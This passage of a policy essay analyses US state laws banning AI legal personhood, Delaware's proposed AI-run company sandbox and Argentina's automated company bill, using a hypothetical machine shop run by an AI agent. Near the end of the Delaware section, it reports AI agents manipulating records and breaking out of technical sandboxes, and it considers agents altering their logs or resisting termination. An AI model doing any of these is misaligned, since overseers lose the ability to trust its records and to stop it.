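The Utah Code is worded more carefully. It forbids courts, the legislature, local councils and rule-making agencies from granting legal personhood to AI or recognising it in AI. It defines legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of an individual, or of a person other than an individual. The second part rules out treating an AI system like a corporation as well as like a human. It is unclear whether "the legal rights and obligations" means the full set or any one of them. If personhood is a bundle of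 rights and obligations, as Kurki argues, a legislature could try to give an AI system only the power to hold title, and Utah's courts would have to decide whether that counted as legal personhood.

The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* (2023) is weaker, since it only changes the state code's general definition of "person" to exclude AI. Liebman does not consider it a true ban, because it guides how other statutes are read and does not forbid anyone from granting AI personhood. An earlier draft would have denied AI "any right personhood entails", which would clearly have covered ownership, but legislators removed those words.

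Tennessee did much the same. The original bill also defined "life" and "human being", but according to LegiList's *SB 837*, the Senate cut it down to one provision, under which a "person" does not include AI, a computer algorithm, a software program, computer hardware or any type of machine. Orrick, a law firm that tracks AI legislation, gives 23 April 2026 as the date the law took effect.

All four laws therefore block the top rung of the ladder of permissions, where an AI system holds title in its own name, although North Dakota and Tennessee do so only through a definition that a later statute could override. None of them restricts the lower rungs. In any of these states, Ana's agent could run the mills, spend the company's money, negotiate the lease and make every business decision, because the company is the legal person that owns the machines. North Dakota's code explicitly counts an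 organisation as a person, and the definition reproduced by Counsel Stack includes "any legal or commercial entity".

Not everyone reads the laws this way. Liebman cites an article in which Linda Halsey argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because the ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies operated through AI. But AI Frontiers argues that the laws do not address whether non-persons may run a company, and suggests that such companies could provide evidence on how AI agents respond to legal incentives. The AI Frontiers reading fits the texts better, at least when a company has an owner. It is less certain for an ownerless company, because a Utah judge who shared Kurki's view that an AI system in irrevocable control of such a company is a legal person might conclude that recognising the company meant recognising the AI system's personhood.

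### Bills that mention control

The longer bills would also bar AI systems from owning property. Under Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, the law could not recognise AI systems as "legal entities capable of owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property". The bill's examples are real estate, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets, but "any form" would include a milling machine. Missouri's bill has nearly the same list. According to its official summary, Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769*, an AI system could not be an "owner, controller, or holder of title".

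A ban on owning property or holding title to it affects only legal relationships, but control can also be physical. In a machine shop, the "controller" is the computer that moves the cutting tool. Ohio's definition of AI covers software that can simulate problem solving through "rules-based logic", which might include the software that runs a fairly ordinary mill. If the bill forbade such software to physically control property, it would shut down much of the state's manufacturing.

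The rest of the bill makes that reading unlikely. The property clause restricts what the law may recognise, and sets no penalty for letting software run a machine. The next sentence assigns assets "managed" by an AI system to the person responsible for the system, so the drafters evidently expected AI systems to keep managing assets. Another clause requires owners to supervise AI systems that could affect people's safety or property, which would be pointless if those systems could not control anything. Still, the wording can be misread. Fox News reported that under the bill AI systems could not "manage bank accounts", which would mean Ana's agent could not pay the electricity bill.

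The sentence on managed assets gives them to the person responsible for the AI system's "development, deployment, or operation", but a different party may be responsible for each. One firm trained the model behind Ana's agent, another may have sold her the agent, and her LLC uses it. Read literally, the bill would let the firm that trained the model claim the mills. A court would surely favour the LLC, which paid for them, but a lender taking the mills as security would want the statute to make their ownership clear.

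For a company that people own and an AI agent runs, the clause on company posts matters more. Ohio's bill would bar an AI system from becoming an officer, director or manager of any legal entity, or from filling any "similar role", and would void any such appointment. Missouri's would do the same. An AIC with an AI agent as its official manager could not comply. Ana's company might comply if she kept the title of manager and the agent only carried out her decisions. But if she approved the agent's proposals without reading them, a court could find that the agent was serving in a "similar role". Her failure to supervise the agent adequately could also count as negligence under the bill.

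The longer bills would probably leave the bottom three rungs alone and block the top four, at least where the AI system's authority was open and official. Owners could try to get around those bills by appointing a human as manager in name only. The four short laws do not require even a nominal human manager.

### Do the bans keep people responsible?

The short laws do less for accountability than their supporters suggest, because a ban on AI personhood rules out the AI system as the party that pays damages without settling who must pay them. Under Maynard's bill, a self-driving car company could not blame a crash on its software as a separate legal person, but it could still argue that it had taken reasonable care and that no human had done anything wrong.

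Under Ohio's bill, the owner or user who directed the AI system would be responsible for any direct or indirect harm, even if somebody had misused the system. The bill defines an owner as anyone who creates, deploys, operates or otherwise exercises authority over the system, so Ana might qualify alongside her company. Developers would be liable for defects. The bill also lists grounds for holding a parent company or other backer liable, including that a subsidiary was deliberately given too little money to pay for the harm it might do. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the committee that these rules would close a loophole for companies that blame their AI agents.

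A legislature could do all this without changing the law on personhood or property. Kalantry points to a recent California law that stops defendants in civil cases from arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The law removes the excuse that worries Claggett and Maynard, but it does not address what an AI system may own. It would not stop a future court from recognising an AI system as an owner, so someone concerned about ownership as well as liability would still want an exclusion law.

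### The objections

AI Frontiers considers the bans premature. It accepts that today's language models probably should not be legal persons, and that legal rights could help a rogue AI agent accumulate wealth and power. But it argues that some limited legal status might later help make advanced agents follow the law, and that nobody yet knows which rights would help. It prefers narrower bans, such as those on AI voting or on AI access to bank accounts or the stock market.

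The last suggestion, a ban on access to bank accounts, would stop Ana's agent from buying steel, which all four existing laws allow. It would also address the concerns of many supporters of an ownership ban more directly, because an agent that can spend freely through a company has little need to own property itself.

Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, objects in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that none of the laws expires, requires anyone to review the science, or distinguishes today's systems from later ones. Rost proposes that a ban lapse after ten years unless legislators renew it, or that a finding by a body such as the National Academies trigger a review.

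Supporters can answer that these are ordinary statutes, and that a later legislature can repeal any of them by majority vote, including Utah's, which purports to bind the legislature itself. Supporters might add that an expiry date would tell companies when to start lobbying, which defeats the purpose of acting early. That is a fair objection to automatic expiry, but it has less force against a compulsory review, which would keep the ban in place while legislators looked at the evidence.

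The courts may also overturn Utah's law. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which seeks legal rights for animals, challenged it in January 2025. Its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) calls the law vague and unconstitutional. Rost says the challenge rests on the separation of powers and is still pending.

Rost also objects that legislators are deciding a scientific question by statute. Ohio's bill declares AI systems "nonsentient" and denies that they have consciousness or self-awareness, and bills in Missouri and Wisconsin contain similar declarations. Rost grants that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness under any leading theory. But in a survey of 582 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI systems would have some form of inner experience within a decade was 25 to 30 percent.

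This objection applies only to the bills, since none of the four laws in force mentions consciousness. The property clauses also don't need the declarations about consciousness, since companies own factories without being conscious. Ohio could delete the declaration and keep every restriction on ownership.

Business groups mostly object to the definitions. TechNet, which represents several leading AI firms, told Ohio legislators that the bill could cover "any data-driven or rules-based software" and that its liability rules posed an existential risk for developers. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who was broadly sympathetic to the bill, agreed that the definition was too wide and would include spellcheckers and GPS navigation. In Missouri, the Chamber of Commerce warned that unclear terms would invite lawsuits and deter investment. None of the longer bills has become law, so nobody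 can measure whether they would have these effects.

The effect of a vague definition depends on the legal consequences attached to it. Utah's statute defines "land" and "body of water" but not artificial intelligence. This has little practical effect, because denying legal personhood to ordinary software such as a spellchecker harms no one. Ohio's bill is just as vague, but its definition would determine who had to supervise a machine, pay when it hurt someone and report the injury to the authorities. A factory owner would therefore need to know whether a twenty-year-old mill counted as AI. Claggett promised in November 2025 to tighten the definition, and a year later was still saying that the committee's bills had problems.

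## The case for AI-run companies with an owner behind them

Ohio's bill would void the appointment of an AI system as a company's manager, but Delaware is considering a type of company that an AI agent must run. The proposed Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) would own property and owe debts in its own name. Its single member would put in the money and could close it down, as could state officials. Supporters think that who runs a factory matters less than whether an identifiable owner has money at stake and somebody can stop the machines.

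The plan appears in the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill dated 2 June. A subcommittee of the state's AI Commission proposed it, and Spotlight Delaware names John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, as the main drafter. The legislature could take it up in January 2027.

### Why Delaware wants a new kind of company

In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue that AI agents will do business whether or not the law is ready, and that a ban would probably fail. John Nay runs Norm Ai, a company that builds laws and regulations into AI systems, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They want to put agents inside a legal entity so that anyone with a claim has a definite party to sue, some capital to collect from and a record of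 what the agent did. Without such an entity, they expect the business to move offshore and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach.

Finding the responsible party is difficult with software. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical household in 2030 whose AI agent makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, while other copies and services from rival developers join in. If the router stopped working, the family would struggle to work out which agent was to blame. Werbach writes in *Agents, Inc*, whose examples include agents that operate machinery, that the law also needs ways to trace causes and make sure there is money for claims. A factory is easier to trace to a responsible party than a group of software agents, because somebody holds the lease and pays for the electricity. For physical capital, the value of an AIC would therefore have to come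 mainly from providing money for claims and records for tracing causes.

Delaware also has a financial motive. Taxes and fees on the companies registered there bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Patibanda-Sanchez has said that a new type of company would be a huge benefit. Each AIC would pay $1,000 a year, so 20,000 of them would add only 1% to that $2 billion. A small trial cannot raise that much, but Patibanda-Sanchez hopes to make AICs permanent if it goes well.

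### Getting permission to start

At first, AICs could exist only inside a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial in which the state relaxes some rules for approved businesses. Suppose Ana wants to move her machine shop into an AIC. She could not apply in her own name, because the applicant must be an entity organised under Delaware law, and the bill does not count individuals as entities. If her LLC were organised in Delaware, it could apply and become the AIC's member.

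The LLC would have to describe the trial's benefits and risks, disclose past convictions and lawsuits, and prove that both it and the future AIC had enough capital. It would also have to swear that it had the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent. The bill does not require anyone to test that ability, but the deciding officials must find the plan for ending the trial sufficient.

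Those officials would form a committee with ten voting members. The Secretary of State would chair it, and the other members would be the Attorney General, the Chief Justice, the chair of the AI Commission, two lawyers, two AI specialists and two people the Secretary chooses. The committee would normally have 30 days to decide, with limited extensions, and applicants could not appeal against a refusal.

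The committee could also waive state licences and regulations that the applicant had listed, but only if the agency responsible for each one agreed. If Ana's shop needed a state permit for waste coolant, the environmental agency could insist on it. The committee could not waive criminal or consumer protection law, and federal workplace safety rules would still apply. According to Spotlight Delaware, neither Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, nor fellow member Allan Kyle could predict which waivers companies would want.

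Each trial could last up to 24 months, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless legislators extended it. These limits suit software better than factories, since a loan for a robot line can easily run longer than two years. The applicant must explain how it would meet or transfer such obligations. But the bill does not list the end of a trial among the events that automatically dissolve an AIC, and it gives these companies perpetual duration, subject to other state law. If the act expired while an AIC still owned a factory, a court might have to decide what kind of company, if any, the owner had become.

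### The agent and its owner

Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the agent would manage the AIC, conduct its business and could bind it to contracts. The draft's definition of property covers everything from land and machines to patents. An AIC could have any lawful purpose except banking, but would have to keep to a written statement of purpose. When Spotlight Delaware asked whether an AIC could operate a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough", but did not believe a company would do this in practice. A reactor would still need a federal licence.

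Under the draft, the company owns the assets, and only the member may sue to enforce the company's rights, although WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* reported that the agent could own assets and file lawsuits. The member also chooses the agent, may change its training, can see every record and can dissolve the company at any time. If the AIC lost its agent, Ana's LLC would have to replace it within 30 days and run the shop in the meantime.

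Several rules are meant to prevent an AIC from losing its owner. An AIC may not be the member of another AIC. A member may transfer its interest only as a whole, to an eligible person or Delaware company. The transfer takes effect only after the public certificate names the new member. If the member dies, dissolves or goes bankrupt and nobody has replaced it, the AIC dissolves automatically.

These rules have gaps. An AIC could apparently own an ordinary Delaware LLC that became the member of a second AIC, although the committee could refuse to admit the second one. Because the member may be an LLC, the certificate does not have to name a human. The AIC must give its registered agent, the firm that receives its legal papers, the contact details of a human representative, but that person does not have to be the beneficial owner.

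The state could close an AIC in two ways. The Secretary of State could immediately suspend the trial and order the company dissolved on reasonable grounds, including harm to Delaware residents. The owner could appeal only to the sandbox committee. A creditor, the Secretary or the Attorney General could also ask the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, to dissolve an AIC that was short of capital, acted unlawfully or strayed from its purpose.

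An AIC's machines could keep running after it is dissolved. The member normally winds up the business, and the AIC may keep operating for a reasonable time to get a better price for its assets. In an emergency, officials would depend on the applicant's own measures for stopping the agent, or on someone cutting the power.

The manager and the member must each document every action in a signed record, and the committee can require regular reports. State Representative Krista Griffith, a member of the subcommittee, said a lawyer would also review the logs, according to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026). *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), a review by the Canadian law firm Fasken, describes limits built into the agent, which would have to check each action against them before taking it. The June text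 requires neither the lawyer's review nor the built-in limits, so committee rules or a later draft would have to add them.

### How much capital is enough

The owner's protection depends partly on whether the AIC is "adequately capitalized". It must meet five conditions at once:

1. It can continue as a going concern, meaning that it can stay in business.
2. It has sufficient capital for its kind of business.
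3. It can pay its debts as they fall due.
4. Its total assets exceed its total liabilities plus a minimum capital amount.
5. Its cash and similar assets are at least equal to that minimum.

The liabilities in the fourth condition include contingent ones, such as a debt the company will owe only if it loses a lawsuit. The draft gives no figure for the minimum, which the Secretary of State would set.

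Suppose the minimum is $0.5 million, and an AIC has equipment worth $5.0 million, cash of $0.6 million and debts of $4.0 million. It then buys a $1.2 million robot line entirely with borrowed money. The last column shows what happens if it does this ten times.

| | At the start | After one robot line | After ten robot lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $5.0m | $6.2m | $17.0m |
| Cash | $0.6m | $0.6m | $0.6m |
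| Total assets | $5.6m | $6.8m | $17.6m |
| Debts | $4.0m | $5.2m | $16.0m |
| Debts plus minimum capital | $4.5m | $5.7m | $16.5m |
| Margin | $1.1m | $1.1m | $1.1m |

The margin stays at $1.1 million because each purchase raises assets and debts by the same amount. The fourth condition therefore does not limit how much machinery an AIC may hold, as long as the machines are worth what it paid for them.

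The same margin also gives less protection as the company grows. If the equipment lost a tenth of its value at the start, the company would still pass with $0.6 million to spare. After ten robot lines, the same percentage loss would cost it $1.7 million and leave it owing more than it owned. The definition doesn't specify whether the company counts machines at their purchase price or at what a buyer would pay, which matters a good deal because new machines often lose resale value once installed.

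Other conditions could stop the growth sooner. If the lender wanted a 20% deposit on the first robot line, the company would pay $0.24 million and have $0.36 million left in cash, so the member would have to add $0.14 million to reach the minimum. Loan repayments would also grow with each purchase, so an AIC whose new robots did not earn enough would fail the third condition and eventually the first.

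The second condition could be the strictest, because a court might decide that a foundry needs far more capital than a bookkeeping service. But the bill does not define "sufficient", and an owner might not learn what it means until a dispute. It would be simpler for the Secretary to set the minimum at, say, 10% of the equipment's value. The example company would start with the same $0.5 million minimum, but after ten robot lines it would need $1.7 million and would fail the fourth and fifth conditions. The draft seems to allow such a rule, although the drafters may have had a single figure in mind.

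All five conditions concern the company's ability to meet its obligations. A profitable AIC could pass them while owning a hundred factories.

### Does the owner have to pay?

Under section 81-303 of the draft, an AIC's debts belong only to the AIC. Being the member does not by itself make the member personally liable for them, "by way of contribution or otherwise". Zeberkiewicz told Spotlight Delaware that this liability shield is the reason a company would want to join the sandbox.

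Section 81-402, however, requires the member to make further contributions whenever the AIC needs them to remain adequately capitalised. Section 81-403 makes the member liable for those contributions and lets the AIC's creditors enforce the duty.

Suppose a robot maims somebody, and a court orders the AIC with $5.6 million in assets to pay $3.0 million. Its debts rise to $7.0 million, and it needs more than $7.5 million in assets to cover them and the minimum capital. Ana's LLC owes the injured person nothing under section 81-303, but under sections 81-402 and 81-403 it must pay about $1.9 million into the AIC, and the injured person can go to court to enforce this. If the duty to add capital applies after every loss, the shield does little for the owner except spare it from paying creditors directly.

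Ana's lawyers would point to the words "by way of contribution" and argue that the shield overrides the duty to contribute. They might also advise her to dissolve the AIC at once, because the bill limits a member's liability for claims that survive dissolution to the value of the assets the member has received since then. The injured person would reply that the duty had already arisen, and that section 81-403 would have hardly any purpose if the shield overrode it. This is the better reading of the text, but it conflicts with the drafter's stated aim. Owners would probably want legislators to resolve the point before they put a factory at risk.

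Even if the injured person won, the LLC might have no money. The bill requires proof of the member's own capital with the application, but not afterwards. Ana could later take the LLC's money out, unless the committee had made it a condition that she leave enough in or another law stopped her.

Under the bill, a lawsuit that treats the AIC as the member's instrument or agent must also fail if the AIC was adequately capitalised at the time of the accident, even if the damages later exceed everything it owns. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez say that a member who fails to capitalise the company loses the shield, but under the draft, too little capital only allows claimants to make the instrument or agent argument, which they would still have to win.

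The member remains liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law. A violation also counts as wilful if the member should have known that the law prohibited the conduct. The member is also liable for letting the AIC operate outside its statement of purpose if the member knew or should have known that this was happening. Other laws still apply to the member's own conduct. If Ana's LLC had itself removed a safety fence, its membership of the AIC would be no defence.

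### Somebody hurt by a machine

Before an AIC deals with another business, it must disclose that it is part of a temporary trial, that Delaware does not endorse it, and that its owner has a liability shield, and it must say where to complain. A supplier can then refuse to trade, but someone hit by a driverless forklift while walking past the loading bay did not have that choice.

Griffith defends the bill partly by arguing that AICs would not do business with the general public. The draft achieves this by allowing trials only with a "counterparty", a term that excludes individuals. The rule protects consumers from a bad purchase, but it does not protect people who aren't buying anything, such as the woman at the loading bay.

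The application must describe risks to people who are not counterparties. But when the committee decides on the application, the bill requires it to ensure only that counterparties are safe from a failed trial. Similarly, a company whose trial fails must report how it protected counterparties from harm. The committee could still refuse a dangerous factory or attach conditions to protect the neighbours, but the approval standard does not require it to.

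The injured woman could sue the AIC. The law would presume that the agent knew any fact it possessed or could derive from its abilities and training, and that it intended the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee, so she would not have to prove what was going on inside the software. She would probably not have to sue in the Delaware court that counterparties agree to use. If the accident happened in another state, that state's law might govern the AIC's liability, but Delaware law would still decide whether the member was liable for the AIC's debts.

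Her larger problem would be collecting the money. Suppose again that a court awards her $3.0 million against the company in the first column, and that a lender's $4.0 million loan is secured by all the equipment. If the machines fetch 70% of their stated value in a forced sale, the lender takes all $3.5 million and is still owed $0.5 million. She and the lender then share the remaining $0.6 million in proportion to their claims, which gives her about $510,000. To get more, she would have to enforce the member's duty to contribute or show that the member was itself at fault. A company that cannot pay for the harm it does also has less reason to fear being sued, which lawyers call the judgment-proof problem.

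Insurance would help her more reliably, but the draft does not require any. It only permits an AIC to insure against liabilities connected with someone's role as a member. An earlier article in Technical.ly argued that an AI-run LLC would have reason to buy liability insurance because most businesses demand it from their trading partners. Such policies usually cover injuries to outsiders, so she might be covered because a supplier had insisted on insurance. Fasken asks whether the law should require insurance or a guarantee from a parent company. Either would do more for bystanders than the disclosures do.

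She could also run out of time to claim. A dissolved AIC may publish a notice in a Delaware newspaper that bars most remaining claims after three years, and the ordinary time limits on injury claims may be shorter. The AIC may ask the court to set money aside for expected claims, and the court can appoint a guardian for claimants not yet identified, but the bill does not require the AIC to ask. The member needs to keep the trial's records for only two years after it leaves the sandbox.

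### The critics

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the AIC "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", WHYY reported. Ana's example supports his first point, because her agent already runs the business and her ordinary LLC already gives her limited liability. Nay himself has argued since 2023 that several states' laws do not clearly prevent an agent from running a company without a human in charge. Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that an agent probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in Delaware's rules, according to Government Technology. Ana could avoid that problem by signing the papers herself.

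The new law would leave ordinary LLCs as they are, so a careless owner could keep using one and avoid the records, minimum capital and inspections required of an AIC. A more careful owner might accept those requirements in return for a waiver or a clearer legal position. The sandbox would show officials how volunteers behave, but it would not bring most AI-run businesses under the supervision that the argument about anonymous commerce seems to require.

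Critics disagree about whether the shield is too strong. Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, expects "an overly generous liability shield" without a good policy reason, according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*. Delaware Representative Frank Burns thinks it would encourage companies to use riskier models. Ann Lipton, who writes on business law, questions whether an AIC would give owners the protection they want, Jenkins (2026) reports in *Alternative Entities*. The duty to contribute is one reason for doubt. If a court fully enforced that duty against a wealthy member, the member could be worse off than with an ordinary LLC. Baker's objection is stronger if the shield overrides the duty or the member is a company with no assets.

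Patibanda-Sanchez has replied that the state is trying to define "where exactly liability lands", not to shield anyone from it. The bill defines this fairly well for the AIC itself, through the presumptions about what the agent knew and intended, but badly for the member.

Christopher Bruner, a law professor at the University of Georgia, told WHYY that there is no overall plan for dealing with the harm AI-run companies might cause, and that nobody knows which applicants the officials would admit. Delaware's answer is that it would develop such a plan through a small, temporary trial. That is reasonable for a company that processes invoices, but the first serious failure at a chemical plant could be irreversible. The draft does not exclude chemical plants, though it does exclude banks. The subcommittee has mentioned financial technology, education and health care as likely fields for trials,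 so legislators could exclude hazardous industries without losing those trials.

Fasken also reports the objection that damages are only part of what keeps businesses honest. Managers can also lose their jobs, reputations or freedom, and most have a conscience. An AIC's member would still face some of these pressures, but they would not have the same effect on the agent making the daily decisions. Fasken adds that the logs may be unreliable, because AI agents have manipulated records in recent security incidents.

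Callahan responds that the agents in such incidents broke out of technical sandboxes (sealed computing environments), whereas Delaware proposes a legal framework. He compares the sandbox to a firewall and the framework to a fire code, and says nobody scraps the fire code when a fire gets through a wall. The distinction is correct, but a fire code needs inspectors who can trust what they see. If an agent could alter its own logs or resist termination, two of the framework's main safeguards would fail together. Keeping a copy of the logs out of the agent's reach would solve part of the problem, but the June draft does not require it.

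### Congress and the prospects in Delaware

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Matt Meyer with concerns that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from responsibility for reckless acts. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* reports that Comer also cited the risk of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use the rules to shut out competitors. He requested documents going back to January 2025, including internal AI chat logs, by 9 November.

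The concern about outside influence has some basis. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the article promoting AICs came from the official who would run the programme and the founder of the firm developing the framework. Delaware paid Norm Ai's legal entity $10,000 for consulting in September, according to Delaware Public Media, though Nay does not sit on the subcommittee that proposed the draft. Griffith said the subcommittee works separately from the Secretary of State and does not look for vendors. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) notes that many of the records companies submit would also be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law. That would make it harder for outsiders to check whether the committee favoured anyone.

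On 29 October, Meyer objected to receiving the letter so close to an election and said the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down. The election result may matter more to the inquiry. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won the House, so Comer will lose the chair in January. A Democratic successor could still pursue the matter. Burns, a Democrat, has said that concern about AI is not partisan, and that federal control of company law could destroy Delaware's incorporation business.

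The bill is already behind schedule. A 2025 resolution gave the AI Commission until January 2026 to produce legislation, according to Delaware News. By 19 November nobody had introduced the draft, and Griffith said in late October that the full commission had questions about it. Because the bill imposes a tax, three-fifths of the members of each chamber must vote for it to pass.

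## The case for companies with no human owner

Delaware's draft would dissolve an AIC whose member disappeared without a successor. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has promoted what his government calls the non-human corporation, which could operate without a member from the start. According to The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026), AI agents or robots would run the company, it could sign contracts and hold assets, and human shareholders would be optional. This is the sixth rung on the ladder of permissions, where only a court or public authority can end the arrangement.

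Argentine law currently has no provision for a company without people, whether humans or legal persons that humans represent, according to El Cronista. The government's bill, sent to Congress on 29 May 2026, would replace a companies law in force since 1972. *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval, describes a much broader reform, in which founders could write most of their own rules and a company could carry on any lawful activity. Three parts of the bill concern AI, and they keep more people involved than Milei's description suggests.

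### What the bill provides

Article 14, as quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, defines an automated company as a company of any type that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company is liable with its own assets for harm that its AI systems cause to others, and it must include the word "Automated" in its name. Because the article is about workers rather than owners, an automated company would presumably still need whatever shareholders its type of company requires.

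Few factories would meet this definition today. Even Ana's small shop needs a technician, and an outside contractor might not help, because human resources are also part of the definition. A company that trades cryptocurrency would qualify much more easily. An owner who disliked the "Automated" label might avoid it by keeping one machinist on the payroll and arguing that the shop could not run without them.

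Article 102, on AI in management, matters more for factories because it seems to apply also to companies with staff. It lets companies use AI systems to carry out operations and make administrative decisions. Researchers at the University of Buenos Aires concluded that the original text even allowed boards made up of AI agents, according to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*. Other legal commentators, cited by The Next Web, say the draft has a "human floor" because any director who sets up or oversees an AI system is still responsible for its actions. But a board made up entirely of AI agents would have no human director to hold responsible.

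Articles 258 to 265 create a separate company type for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). A DAO runs on a protocol, a set of programs that automatically carry out agreed rules and record the results on a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. Members hold tokens, digital units that represent their stakes. The technology must be essential to how the company organises or governs itself, so an ordinary manufacturer could not become a DAO just by keeping its share register on a blockchain.

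The draft requires more people in a DAO than in an automated company. The administrators must be human, and the public register records their appointment and removal. A human representative must sign anything that needs a person's signature. The DAO also needs a human compliance officer where money-laundering rules apply.

Another human, the promoter, signs the founding document and has unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. This liability ends once the DAO is properly registered. A promoter who ordered a robot line the week before registration could be personally liable for it until then, but would owe nothing for a line the DAO ordered a month later.

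A DAO must also have owners. Its founding document must explain how the protocol ensures that only members whose identity has been checked can acquire or transfer a stake. If someone changes the protocol so that it no longer does this, the company must dissolve. Milei has also written that companies under the new law would have to disclose their ultimate beneficial owners, a requirement that a company without owners would struggle to meet. The quoted provisions suggest that AI agents may replace the staff and perhaps the directors of an automated company, but not its owners. They fit this reading better than The Next Web's, which is that the bill lets AI agents own a company with no shareholders at all. On the narrower reading, the draft stops at the fifth rung, and the idea of a company with no owner comes mainly from the president's description of the bill.

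### Why register a company that nobody owns?

Milei set out the idea in a *Financial Times* article, with contributions from Federico Sturzenegger, the minister of deregulation. PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss* reports the article's central claim that AI systems exercising independent judgement in unpredictable environments cannot exist without limited liability. Milei compared the reform to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602 and said limited liability made the Industrial Revolution possible.

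That is a reasonable argument for attracting investors, but it barely applies to a company with no owners to protect, so Milei needs a different reason for making shareholders optional. Limited liability might still help the founders or the AI system's developer if a court would otherwise treat them as the people behind the business.

The more relevant reason is enforcement. Milei has argued on social media that a defined legal category would make AI-run entities easier to regulate. The authorities can watch a registered company, fine it, disable it, take its assets or dissolve it, but they have nothing to act against when software is unregistered. Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the government's companies inspectorate, made a similar point to senators about DAOs. Infobae's *El oficialismo hace cuentas en el Senado para destrabar el último lote* (2026) quotes him as saying that DAOs already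 operate without any specific regulation, and that the state can either look away or regulate them.

A supporter could add that requiring a human shareholder does not guarantee a real owner, because an AI-run business could pay somebody to hold the shares and ask no questions. A public register that listed no owner would at least be accurate, and lenders and suppliers could decide whether to deal with such a company.

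The rest of the bill weakens this argument, however, because it would take away some of the powers that make a name on a register useful to officials. It would forbid public registries from issuing resolutions that restrict what the law allows. La Nueva's *El Senado debate la ley de Sociedades que permite armar empresas* adds that state restrictions would be exceptional and that officials would have to interpret them narrowly. Inspectors could ask a DAO how its technology works, but they would need a court order to see any part of the protocol protected by intellectual property or trade secrets. In an AI-run company, that part might be what explains a robot's actions.

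### Harari's and Suleyman's objections

The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied that company law exists partly to keep a clearly accountable human behind a company's decisions. He warns more broadly that legal personhood would let AI systems use economic and political systems that, until now, only humans and the organisations they run have been able to use. A company can open accounts, hire lawyers, go to court and pay for lobbying, and an AI system in charge of one could do all of this in the company's name.

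Harari also argues that criminal law would lose its force. In the Buenos Aires Times's (2026) summary, AI executives could ruin companies and dismiss people unjustly without consequences, because there are no prisons for them. The dismissal example applies to an ordinary company with AI agents on its board, but not to an automated company, which by definition needs no employees. Infobae's opinion article *Corporaciones no humanas* (2026) raises the related objection that a non-human company could act at superhuman speed and do widespread damage, yet pay for it only from a pool of assets whose limits were set beforehand.

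The two sides also disagree about the Dutch East India Company. Harari points out that it burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619, renamed the city Batavia and ruled the region from there as a private empire. He warned that Buenos Aires risked becoming a "new Batavia". The company had human directors and shareholders throughout, so its history is poor evidence that removing humans makes a company dangerous. It better supports the view that a company can become very hard to control once it has enough ships, weapons and warehouses far from the courts that created it.

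Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, took Harari's side and wrote that AI agents deserve no more legal standing than a laptop. He has also argued that developers should resist any illusion that their systems are quasi-persons deserving rights. This objection is stronger against the phrase "non-human corporation" than against the draft bill, under which the company would hold the rights and property and the AI agent would have no legal standing of its own. The objection would apply more directly to a company with no owner, since Kurki would count an AI system in irrevocable control of one as a legal person.

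### A factory that nobody owns

Suppose Ana gave up her shares and the machine shop became an ownerless company with the AI agent in charge. Milei compares such a company with unregistered software, but software without legal status cannot own a mill. If the law did not allow ownerless companies, the mills would belong to another company or person, whose name would probably be on the lease and the electricity bill. Registration therefore adds less for a factory than for a business made only of code.

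| What the state might do | What it would mean for the shop | What registration adds |
|---|---|---|
| Watch it | Inspect the building, count the machines and read the meter | Accounts, and a name to look up |
| Fine it | Take money from its bank account | A legal person that owes the fine |
| Disable it | Cut the power or padlock the door | Very little |
| Take its assets | Seize the machines and sell them | Clear evidence of who owns them |
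| Dissolve it | Sell everything, pay the creditors and close the company | A company to dissolve |

The physical steps in the table also answer part of Harari's point about prison. The state does not have to frighten a factory's manager if it can seize the factory. Seizure would be enough to deal with an unpaid debt or a series of defective parts, but it would come too late to prevent an explosion. Money is harder to seize than machines, since the bill would let members contribute digital assets as capital, and an agent could send those abroad before a court officer reached the industrial estate.

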